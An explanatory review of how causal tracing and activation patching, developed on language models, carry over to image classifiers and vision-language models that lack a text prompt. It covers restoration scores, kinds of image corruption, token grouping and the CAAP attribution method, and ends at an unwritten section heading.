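# Causal tracing and activation patching in vision models that take no text prompt

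## What do causal tracing and activation patching measure, and what does a text prompt give them?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network a prediction depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers that its components compute on the way to an output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, overwrites a few chosen activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes. Causal tracing is one form of this. Here the researcher takes an input that the network handles correctly, damages it until the prediction fails, and then restores the undamaged activations one site at a time to see which of them bring the prediction back. (A site is a place in the network, such as one layer at one position in the input.)

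Causal tracing and activation patching belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers developed both techniques on language models. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, found that causal tracing had been used extensively on language models but only to a limited degree on models that combine text with images. Image classifiers that take no text differ even more from language models. Such a network receives an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It has no text prompt, and much of what makes causal tracing results interpretable in a language model comes from the prompt.

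### From drug trials to neurons

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than causal tracing and activation patching, splits the effect of a treatment into a direct part and a part that travels through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect on health then combines the drug's direct effect with the aspirin's effect. Vig and colleagues treat the components of a language model, such as single neurons, as mediators, like the aspirin in this example.

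Vig and colleagues used gender bias as their case study. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. For the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

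The indirect-effect experiment is activation patching under another name. It has an advantage over drug trials, where a patient either took the drug or didn't, because researchers can run the same network on both prompts as often as they like.

### Inside a vision transformer

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each token in a sequence as a vector and updates those vectors over a stack of layers. In text, the tokens are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the same architecture to images with as few changes as possible.

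The image first has to become a sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square image patches, each P pixels on a side. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each image patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest of their three models), called an image token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, since a transformer otherwise has no record of where a token came from. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn even which image patches are neighbours. It also puts one extra vector, the CLS (short for "class") token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image.

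Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads, 12 per layer in ViT-Base, move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. After that an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

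vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They can replace a token's whole residual stream after one layer, or only what one MLP or attention head added to it. ViT-Base has 12 layers and, for a 224-pixel image, 197 tokens, so a sweep over the residual stream alone covers 2,364 sites.

After the last layer, a classification head takes only the CLS token's vector as input. In a fine-tuned model, the head is a single linear layer with one output, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), one vector can represent the entire image because the CLS token attends to every image patch. In a vision transformer, every token can draw on every other token from the first layer on, unlike in GPT-style language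 models, where a token draws only on the tokens before it.

### The three runs

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the form of causal tracing that later work copied. They wanted to know where a language model stores facts. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and turned the subject and relation into a prompt. For example, the model should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A prompt that names an entity and leaves one of its properties for the model to supply is a subject-relation query.

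The model then runs three times. In the clean run, it gets the unaltered prompt, and the researchers save every vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of token vectors in general. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the input still contains the question but no longer identifies its subject. In the patched run, the model gets the same noisy input, but the researchers restore the vector at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on that vector.

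Meng and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly and sampled the noise ten times for each. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report this gap, which they call the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

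Another group of effective sites lay in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The early site was more surprising, so the researchers studied it further by restoring only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs at its token. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. The MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers still did. Freezing attention did not have this effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorised facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

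The exact numbers are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoration at layer 15, about 6.5 points above the corrupted run rather than 8.7. The site is the same with either figure. Some individual cases also differ from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a much weaker peak when they corrupted the input by swapping the subject for a different one instead of adding noise. Whether a located site is also the right place to edit a fact is a separate question.

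Studies of newer language models have mostly found the same early MLP site, but two disagree about Qwen. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the site in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced a LLaMA model, a Qwen model and two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words using the context on both sides. They found the early MLP site in all four, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. In Qwen, early attention also contributed, but less than the MLPs. The Qwen model that Choe and colleagues feature has 1.5 billion parameters and Park and Jo's has 7 billion, which may or may not explain the difference.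 The early MLP site is common in language models but probably not universal among transformers.

### The restoration score

Percentage points travel badly between models, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs varies so much. A restoration score divides by that gap:

restoration score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measurement taken on a different run. A score of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and a score of 1 means it recovered everything lost to the damage.

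Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a zebra. In the clean run, the logit for "zebra" exceeds the logit for "horse" by 5.0. Blurring the stripes shrinks this lead to 1.0 in the corrupted run. Restoring one site to its clean activation raises the lead to 3.4. The patch recovers 2.4 of the 4.0 lost to the blur, so the score is 2.4/4.0 = 0.6.

The measurement in this example is a logit difference, the score of one class before the softmax minus the score of a rival class. Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability, as do Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They reason that components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of the total, so a component contributes a roughly fixed amount to a logit difference. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending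 on the starting probability. The subtraction also removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as a feature that favours four-legged animals in general.

The logit difference can mislead, though. A corrupted picture might look so much like a horse that the difference falls from 5.0 to −5.0. If a patch then disrupts the computation and leaves the two logits equal, the difference is 0 and the score is 5.0/10.0 = 0.5, even though the patch restored no information about zebras. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits too.

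The score also isn't strictly a share, because it can exceed 1 when a patch overshoots the clean run and fall below 0 when a patch makes the result worse. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) points this out for image encoders, using the same three runs and formula with an image-text similarity score as the measurement. Scores from different sites don't sum to 1 either, since a vector restored at layer 10 already contains what layer 9 contributed.

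The score is erratic when its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is small. Meng and colleagues found that weaker noise narrowed this gap so much that they could hardly make out the effect of any one site. The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Dividing the averages that Meng and colleagues report gives about 0.47 for the best single vector, 0.35 for the MLPs and 0.09 for attention. Park and Jo compute the score for each fact and then average, which generally gives different numbers.

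### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

Causal tracing copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. A researcher can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising, respectively, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour while the rest of the input stays corrupted. Noising tests whether the site is necessary, by checking if the behaviour survives without the right information there.

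Their example is a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both to work, restoring either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so a researcher who only restores will miss both. Inserting a corrupted version of either one into a clean run, however, breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, so restoring identifies both, but corrupting A alone in a clean run changes nothing because B still works.

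Real networks contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that have little effect until someone disables another head, and then replace part of that head's effect. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A site can therefore matter a great deal in normal operation and still show only a small effect in a test of necessity.

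Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a component's clean value already reflects everything computed upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head alone doesn't, since the word "Peace" is still corrupted. From these results, a researcher might wrongly credit the neuron with the whole computation.

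A high restoration score shows that a site is sufficient for the inputs and kind of damage tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often write as if it showed that the site is *the* mechanism. That claim also requires the site to be necessary and unique, and other pathways may be just as sufficient. They regard testing in both directions as a practical step that narrows the gap between evidence and claim but doesn't close it. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports.

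### What the prompt fixes

All of this applies to any network. Meng and colleagues' experiments had a further advantage, because the text prompt determined several things before anyone changed an activation. This is easy to overlook because it takes no extra work in text.

A text prompt makes it clear which tokens make up the subject. Meng and colleagues built prompts from templates with a slot for a name, such as "{} plays the sport of", so they knew exactly which tokens to damage and which to leave alone. The last token of the name also gave them a comparable position in a thousand prompts of different lengths. Without such a position, an average over a thousand facts would have no peak. An object in a photograph covers a different set of image tokens in every picture, and somebody has to mark which ones. S and colleagues did this by comparing each token's square with a box that annotators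 had drawn around the target. Even then, an object has no equivalent of the last subject token, because the order of image tokens comes from cutting up the grid and has nothing to do with where an object begins or ends.

The prompt also lets the researcher change one property while holding the others fixed. "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" share a subject but call for different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between these two prompts locates the part of the model that determines which attribute it outputs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the part that handles the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the part that handles the language.

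An image classifier has no prompt through which a researcher can choose the property to ask about. It scores every picture on the same list of classes, and a researcher who subtracts the "horse" score from the "zebra" score is choosing what to compare after a computation that would have been the same for any other choice. Training can fix one question for the model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. Copying a middle-layer activation of one object from an image with two objects into a run on an image with one changed the prediction from 1 to 2. This model always answers "how many?", and a researcher can't ask it a second question about the same picture, as one can with a text prompt by changing "city" to "country".

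The position where a model gives its answer is easy to identify. A GPT-style model predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, while Park and Jo had to read their diffusion models at the first blanked-out position. A classifier of the kind Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has a fixed position for its answer, the CLS token after the last layer.

With text, Meng and colleagues could produce other inputs for comparison almost mechanically. Changing the template while keeping the subject and relation gives a paraphrase. Changing the subject while keeping the relation and answer gives what they call a neighbourhood prompt. For example, a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower becomes one about the location of the Louvre, which is also in Paris. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts whose subjects differ but have the same number of tokens, so that every position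 in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other. Patching between the two prompts then excludes components that treat both alike. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only register that the answer should be a country.

The closest thing in vision is a counterfactual pair, two images meant to differ only in the property under study. The images may also differ in other ways, because photographs have no template to keep everything else fixed, as a text template does word for word.

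| What a subject-relation query fixes | How the text does it | Nearest counterpart in an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where the subject sits | The tokens of its name, with the last one as a common landmark | Partial: the image tokens that cover the object, once somebody has marked them; no common landmark |
| Which property the prompt asks for | The relation words, such as "in the city of" | **None**: every image gets the same list of class scores |
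| Where to read the answer | The last token of the prompt | Close: the CLS token after the last layer |
| Which other inputs make a fair comparison | The same template with another subject, or the same question in other words | Partial: a counterfactual pair, with no template to hold the rest of the picture fixed |

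## What does patching show when the image is noised, blurred or blanked?

The easiest way to get a second image for activation patching is to damage the first one, and researchers who apply causal tracing to images often do this. The kind of damage and the number of image tokens restored at once both affect which sites look important, but the number of tokens gets less attention.

### What each kind of damage removes

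*X-Edit* (2026), which studies vision transformers that classify medical images, follows Meng and colleagues' method most directly. It adds Gaussian noise to the image's token embeddings, then restores the clean MLP activation in one layer at a time and records how much of the correct label's probability returns. Meng and colleagues traced only facts that their model completed correctly, but *X-Edit* traces images that the classifier gets wrong. Even a perfect restoration would therefore reproduce the wrong diagnosis, and the score measures the return of whatever probability the correct label had in the clean run.

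Other researchers add the noise to the pixels. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does this with vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text.

Noise on pixels and noise on tokens aren't interchangeable. If W is the linear map that turns pixels into tokens, then

change in the token = W × noise on the pixels.

Pixel noise damages fine texture much more than broad areas of light and dark. Suppose one number in the token is the average brightness of a 16-by-16 image patch. Averaging 256 independent noise values shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of √256 = 16, so this number barely changes. In a number that records the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the noise is √2 times as large as in a single pixel. Noise added to the tokens instead affects all their numbers equally, and the result doesn't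 correspond to any realistic photograph. A researcher can also look at a picture with noisy pixels and judge what is still recognisable, which isn't possible with noisy tokens.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Like pixel noise it destroys fine detail, but it adds no false detail, and colours and rough shapes survive. A blurred zebra is still a greyish animal on four legs. Diffusion noise comes from image generators that learn to undo noise step by step. In its standard form it mixes the picture with noise in changing proportions:

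noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from 1 to 0. At a = 0.25 the picture has half its original contrast, under noise at 87% of full strength. Ordinary Gaussian noise leaves the picture at full contrast and piles noise on top, so diffusion noise can remove a picture more completely.

The network still computes something from a blank image, since the position embeddings remain and a plain white square is an input like any other, but the image contains no evidence for any particular object. A patched site can therefore look sufficient only because nothing in the image supports a different answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model was given a picture of pure random noise, with the activations of the text tokens patched in from a run on the real picture. Its accuracy was at least 81.9% on every task. When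 the same kind of activations were patched between two real pictures, they didn't override the image, because the second picture supplied evidence for a different answer.

Damage can also be limited to one property, such as colour. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project, used greyscale copies of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier, a 12-layer vision transformer, often failed without colour, for example mistaking a grey deer for a cat. Restoring one layer at a time had no distinctive effect. Restoring three adjacent layers at a time worked best around the fourth layer and at the end of the network, though for a picture of a car the sixth layer mattered more than the fourth. Because greyscale leaves shapes intact, these layers are presumably involved with colour rather than with deer or cars in general.

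According to the project's description, the restored activations are the values of all the tokens after a layer. But restoring every token's whole vector after any layer would reproduce the clean run from that point on. The differences between layers make sense only if the researchers restored less than that, perhaps just the attention outputs.

### The evidence from language models

Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with swapped subjects is the best evidence that the kind of damage matters. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, however many adjacent layers they restored. In some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping gave the sharper peak.

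Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in a simpler task, where GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads, called "name movers", that copy the name they attend to. On intact sentences, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and attended to "John", which was now the right answer. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The noise had removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it.

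Restoration scores differed depending on whether tokens were swapped or noise was added. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers gave a score of 1.04 after a swap, a full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. One head that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise makes the input out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, so the network no longer works in its usual way, but they call their evidence tentative. They advise swapping tokens whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable substitute exists.

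Researchers often have to noise, blur or blank an image classifier's input because they can't swap a zebra for a horse in a photograph as neatly as "Mary" for "John" in a sentence. They can come closer by painting the object out and filling in the background. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also warns that, in models that take images, the choice of corruption and output measure can change where patching locates an effect.

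Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several layers together inflates a peak. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. One reason may be that a window keeps corrupted information out for several layers in a row. The three-layer windows in the greyscale experiment could have inflated its results in the same way.

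### Noise on hundreds of tokens

Causal tracing in a language model usually corrupts fewer than five tokens, but an image supplies hundreds. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied two vision-language models: LLaVA, with 576 image tokens, and a multimodal version of Phi-2, with 729. They asked questions such as which city the building in a picture stands in. They first tried the standard method, adding noise to all the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture ("this building"). They found no site where restoration recovered the answer, even when they restored ten layers together.

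They instead kept the image unchanged and edited the question, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the model no longer needed the image. They then restored activations from the original question, and this time sites appeared in the MLPs of the first four layers. This works well for a model that takes text, but an image classifier has no words to replace.

The failure isn't universal. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added noise to every image token in five models, including a later version of LLaVA. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the clean tokens, and it reduced accuracy to chance when the models were asked whether an object was in the picture. Each model still had between 26 and 48 attention or MLP components that passed the paper's statistical test.

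Two differences may explain this. First, Basu and colleagues restored one token position at a time and measured probability, whereas Liu and colleagues restored the whole output of an attention or MLP layer and measured a logit difference. Second, Liu and colleagues kept the components whose effect differed reliably between correct answers and hallucinations (claims to see an object that isn't there). This criterion is easier to meet because a component can meet it without restoring the answer on its own.

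In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how many image tokens must be restored to offset noise in three small vision-language models. They added heavy Gaussian noise to pictures, then restored a random subset of image tokens in the last layer of the image encoder, the vision transformer that processes the picture before the language model does. They had to restore roughly a third of the tokens to recover half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Choosing tokens with large or highly variable activations was never better than choosing at random. With damage this widespread, restoring one token out of 576 at a time will often have very little effect.

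### Influential tokens outside the object

S and colleagues restored single tokens to find where in the picture the influential ones lie. They began with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each picture came with a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and a box around the thing described. They added Gaussian noise to the picture and scored each token at each layer by how much of the similarity between picture and phrase came back when they restored it.

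Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's restoration score and its overlap with the box around the lady was 0.062, so overlap accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in scores. The correlation rose slightly in later layers but stayed weak in all of them. If CLIP's match depended on the tokens that cover the lady, scores should be high inside the box and low outside it.

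They then tested six larger vision-language models with two other kinds of damage, diffusion noise and blur. The correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.091 under diffusion noise and from −0.022 to 0.052 under blur. The kind of damage affected the size of the scores more than their location. The best token in Qwen-2.5 had an average score of 0.54 under diffusion noise and 0.80 under blur, while the best token in LLaVA-1.5 had 0.95 under diffusion noise and 0.64 under blur. Most of these figures average ten runs with different random seeds, but SmolVLM, whose correlations were closest to zero, had only one run per kind of damage.

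The overlap measure deserves a closer look. S and colleagues used intersection over union, the area that a token's image patch P shares with the box B, divided by the area that the two cover together:

IoU = |P ∩ B| / |P ∪ B|.

This is a standard measure for comparing two boxes of similar size, but an image patch is tiny. When an image patch lies entirely inside the box, the shared area is the image patch and the combined area is the box, so the overlap is |P|/|B|. On a 14-by-14 grid, a box that fills a quarter of the picture covers 49 image patches, so even a token in the centre of the object has an overlap of only 1/49, or about 0.02.

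S and colleagues illustrate influence away from the target with a token that has a restoration score of 0.718 and an overlap of only 0.049. But a token wholly inside a box the size of 20 image patches would have an overlap of 1/20, which is about the same, so this token may be on the object.

Whether this also undermines the correlation depends on whether they calculated it within each picture or across pictures. Within one picture, every token fully inside the box has the same overlap and every token outside has zero. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers, so it would still be high if the influential tokens were inside. Across pictures there is a problem, because a token inside a small box gets a much higher overlap than one inside a large box, for reasons unrelated to the network. Dividing the shared area by the area of the image patch instead would avoid this, since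 every token fully inside a box would get 1. The criticism doesn't affect their observation that several of the highest-scoring tokens had no overlap with the box.

The scores are also hard to judge. S and colleagues recovered 72% of the gap with a single token, which is surprising because Piórczyński and colleagues needed a third of the tokens to recover half. A small gap may have inflated the score, but S and colleagues don't report how far the noise lowered the similarity.

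### Inserting part of a photograph into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, reached a nearly opposite result with image classifiers. Their method, CAAP, gives each image patch a score for how much it supports a chosen class. It works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and on a plain white image, and save the activations of every layer from both runs.
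2. Choose an image patch and take the 3-by-3 block of image tokens centred on it.
3. Start a patched run. In the first two thirds of the layers (16 out of 24 in a large model), give these nine tokens their values from the photograph. Give all other image tokens their values from the white image.
4. Recompute the CLS token through all the layers as it attends to this mixture. After the first two thirds, let the nine tokens update normally as well.
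5. Compute the probability of the chosen class from the CLS token and record it as the score of the image patch.
6. Repeat for every image patch, which produces a map of the photograph.

The procedure uses the class only at step 5, so the same patched runs can produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The CLS token doesn't affect the image tokens here, so the researchers can give each image patch its own CLS token and compute the whole map in one pass, with identical results.

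Izadi and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. The first test measures faithfulness, or whether the classifier depends on the highlighted regions. They deleted pixels from the photograph in order of score, then started from a blurred photograph and sharpened it in the same order, tracking the probability of the class each time. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during sharpening. The combined score is the area under the sharpening curve minus the area under the deletion curve. The second test, the pointing game, counts how often a map's highest-scoring point lies inside a human-made outline of the object.

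They ran both tests on four large vision transformers. ViT and DeiT3 were trained on labelled images, CLIP on captioned images, and DINOv2 on images alone. They compared against ten established methods for making such maps. They also tried plain pixel insertion, which meant pasting the same 3-by-3 block of image patches into a white image and running the classifier on the result.

| Model | Faithfulness: CAAP | Faithfulness: best of ten methods | Pointing game: CAAP | Pointing game: best of ten methods | Pointing game: pixel insertion |
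|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | **30.8** | 22.8 | **73.4%** | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| CLIP-L/14 | **41.5** | 31.0 | **74.2%** | 56.3% | 59.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | **37.0** | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% | **52.3%** |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | **35.8** | **82.8%** | 70.3% | 62.5% |

CAAP did well overall, with two exceptions. One of the ten methods was more faithful on DeiT3. On DINOv2, the top point of CAAP's map missed the object more than half the time, and pasting in raw pixels worked better. The pointing-game figures each have an uncertainty of about 4 points, so this 11-point gap is only suggestive. CAAP also scored higher on the small and base versions of DINOv2, with 57.8% and 57.0%. The weaker DINOv2 result may be partly because information about an object can end up in background tokens.

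Pixel insertion is the most informative comparison because it differs from CAAP in just one respect. Both put the same nine squares on a white background, but CAAP's tokens have already exchanged information with the rest of the photograph. That exchange helped to find the object on three of the four models.

CAAP's advantage in faithfulness is smaller than published, though. For pixel insertion on DeiT3, the combined score should be the difference between the two areas, 64.50 and 33.33, which is 31.17, but Izadi and colleagues list 22.16. The corrected score is only about 2 points below CAAP's. The combined scores for pixel insertion are also wrong for the other three models. After correction, CAAP leads by about 17 points on ViT, 10 on CLIP and 7 on DINOv2.

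Izadi and colleagues also tried replacing the white image with black, average-coloured, noisy or blurred-noise images, which made little difference to faithfulness and a modest difference to the pointing game. The size of the patched block mattered more. Patching a single token gave the worst results, and all three larger shapes improved both faithfulness and location. They also patched from the first layer to different depths, and intermediate depths worked best. Their explanation is that tokens of the same object attend mostly to each other up to the middle layers, then increasingly attend to the background. The tokens contain little evidence for a class if patching stops too early, and a good deal of information about the rest of the scene if it continues too long.

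CAAP has its own out-of-distribution problem. Each activation in the patched run comes from an ordinary run on a whole image, but the patched run mixes nine tokens from a photograph with about two hundred from a white square, a combination that never occurs naturally. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that vision transformers appear to tolerate it, citing weaker results in convolutional networks, an older design that processes images through local filters. Insertion scores were lower in the convolutional networks, but combined scores, at 42 to 49, were higher than for any of the four transformers, so the evidence that transformers are especially tolerant is weak. In convolutional networks, CAAP was only 0.2 to 2.2 points more faithful than a map made by deleting pixels.

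The faithfulness test isn't neutral either, since it uses half-deleted and half-blurred photographs. It may favor a method that selects evidence strong enough to remain effective on a white background.

### Why the two methods disagree

S and colleagues found almost no relation between influence and the object in CLIP, but CAAP's map for a CLIP model peaked on the object about three times out of four. The choice of network is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The direction of patching isn't the reason either, because both methods copy clean activations into a damaged run, though they differ in almost every other way.

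| | Causal tracing of CLIP | CAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the clean activations | Noisy version of the same photograph | Plain white image |
| Image tokens restored together | 1 | 9 |
| Layers restored together | 1 | The first two thirds |
| Other image tokens | Recomputed after the patch | Fixed at their white-image values |
| Output | Similarity to one phrase | Probability of one class among many |
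| Comparison with the object | Correlation with intersection over union | Whether the top point lies on the object |

Group size is probably one of the causes. Neither study varies these features one at a time between the two methods, but single tokens did worst in Izadi and colleagues' test, which gives this explanation some support. The number of layers could also contribute. A token restored at one layer mixes with its noisy neighbours in the next, while CAAP keeps its nine tokens clean for 16 layers, and the CLS token can draw on them in each.

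How each method treats the other tokens may matter just as much. In causal tracing, a restored background token can affect the output by passing information to any other token. CAAP prevents this by fixing the rest of the image at its blank values, so it measures only what the CLS token can get directly from a small region. This is narrower than measuring influence on the output by any path, so CAAP's results would probably stay closer to the object.

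Noise makes a picture a worse match for the phrase about the lady, but probably also for "a street" and "a sunny day". If restoring a token makes the picture look more like a normal photograph, its similarity to all of these phrases may rise, and a score based on one phrase can't be used to distinguish this from a rise specific to the lady. CAAP's class probability depends on the other classes, so a rise in all the class scores at once largely cancels out. S and colleagues could test this by subtracting the similarity to a rival phrase, much as a logit difference subtracts the logit of a rival class.

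The last row of the table has limited explanatory value. The pointing game would be the more lenient test, because a map can have its peak on the object and still be poor elsewhere. But Izadi and colleagues also used every pixel to measure how well a map covers the object while leaving out the background. On CLIP, CAAP scored 66.4 out of 100 by this measure, and the best of the other ten methods scored 57.0. The photographs may account for some of the gap, however. Izadi and colleagues used ImageNet, where a picture typically has one main subject, while a phrase like "the lady with the blue shirt" is needed when there are several candidates.

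Neither study inserted corrupted activations into a clean run, and doing so could produce yet another map. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* notes that when two groups together include all the tokens, corrupting one group in a clean run creates the same mixture as restoring the other group in a corrupted run. The paper applies this to image tokens and text tokens. In a classifier, one could divide the tokens into those on the object and all the rest. Corrupting the object tokens at some layer would then show whether the rest can support the prediction without them.

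### Repairing common corruptions

The damage described so far is artificial and mostly severe, whereas ordinary photographs have milder problems. Piórczyński and colleagues simulated these with a standard set of 15 corruptions: sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Even at the highest severity, these lowered the average accuracy of their three vision-language models by only 8 to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about real scenes.

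The researchers restored either the attention output or the MLP output of one image encoder layer at a time, for all tokens together. They measured the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and calculated a restoration score over 100 images for each corruption. As a check, they also restored the entire output of a layer, which reproduced the clean result exactly, as expected.

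The best place to patch differed between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, patching the first MLP undid most of the damage from blur and digital faults, and patching either of two attention sites, one halfway through the model and one at the end, helped with nearly all corruptions. In Ovis2-4B, the effect was spread over attention in the middle layers and MLPs in the last ones. InternVL3-2B had no strong site, and restoring some early parts on their own made its answers worse under blur and similar damage.

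In Ovis2, restoring the MLP in the last layer seemed to recover almost the entire gap. Piórczyński and colleagues give a reason not to read much into this result. That MLP supplies most of the magnitude of its layer's output, so restoring it comes close to restoring the entire layer. No other single part recovered more than about half of the gap. In Qwen, where recovery occurred also depended on the type of corruption. The maps therefore show where a particular kind of damage can be undone, and are hard to read as showing where a model recognises things.

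The study also has some reassuring evidence about out-of-distribution activations. In Qwen, the researchers gradually moved every image token from its noisy value to its clean one, at four different depths. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion and never fell below its starting level. Intermediate values therefore don't seem to disrupt the model, at least for this model and type of noise. The test doesn't cover mixtures like CAAP's, where neighbouring tokens come from different images.

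Another of their results is a reason for caution when tracing a classifier with noise. They averaged the image tokens into one vector per picture and trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell five types of scene apart. Corruption reduced its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%. They then applied the same shift and rescaling to every corrupted vector, to match the mean and spread of the clean ones, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. The same type of correction on individual tokens did not improve the language model's answers. The results differ because corruption changes each token differently, but averaging cancels out these differences and leaves a shift that most pictures share.

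A classifier that predicts from a single vector may be affected in the same way as the probe. If so, part of a restoration score could come from removing the shift that noise causes in any picture, which has nothing to do with the zebra. Researchers could estimate that part by patching in activations from a clean photograph of something unrelated, because any share of the gap this recovers is not specific to the object.

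## How are matched pairs of images built, and what question does each pair ask?

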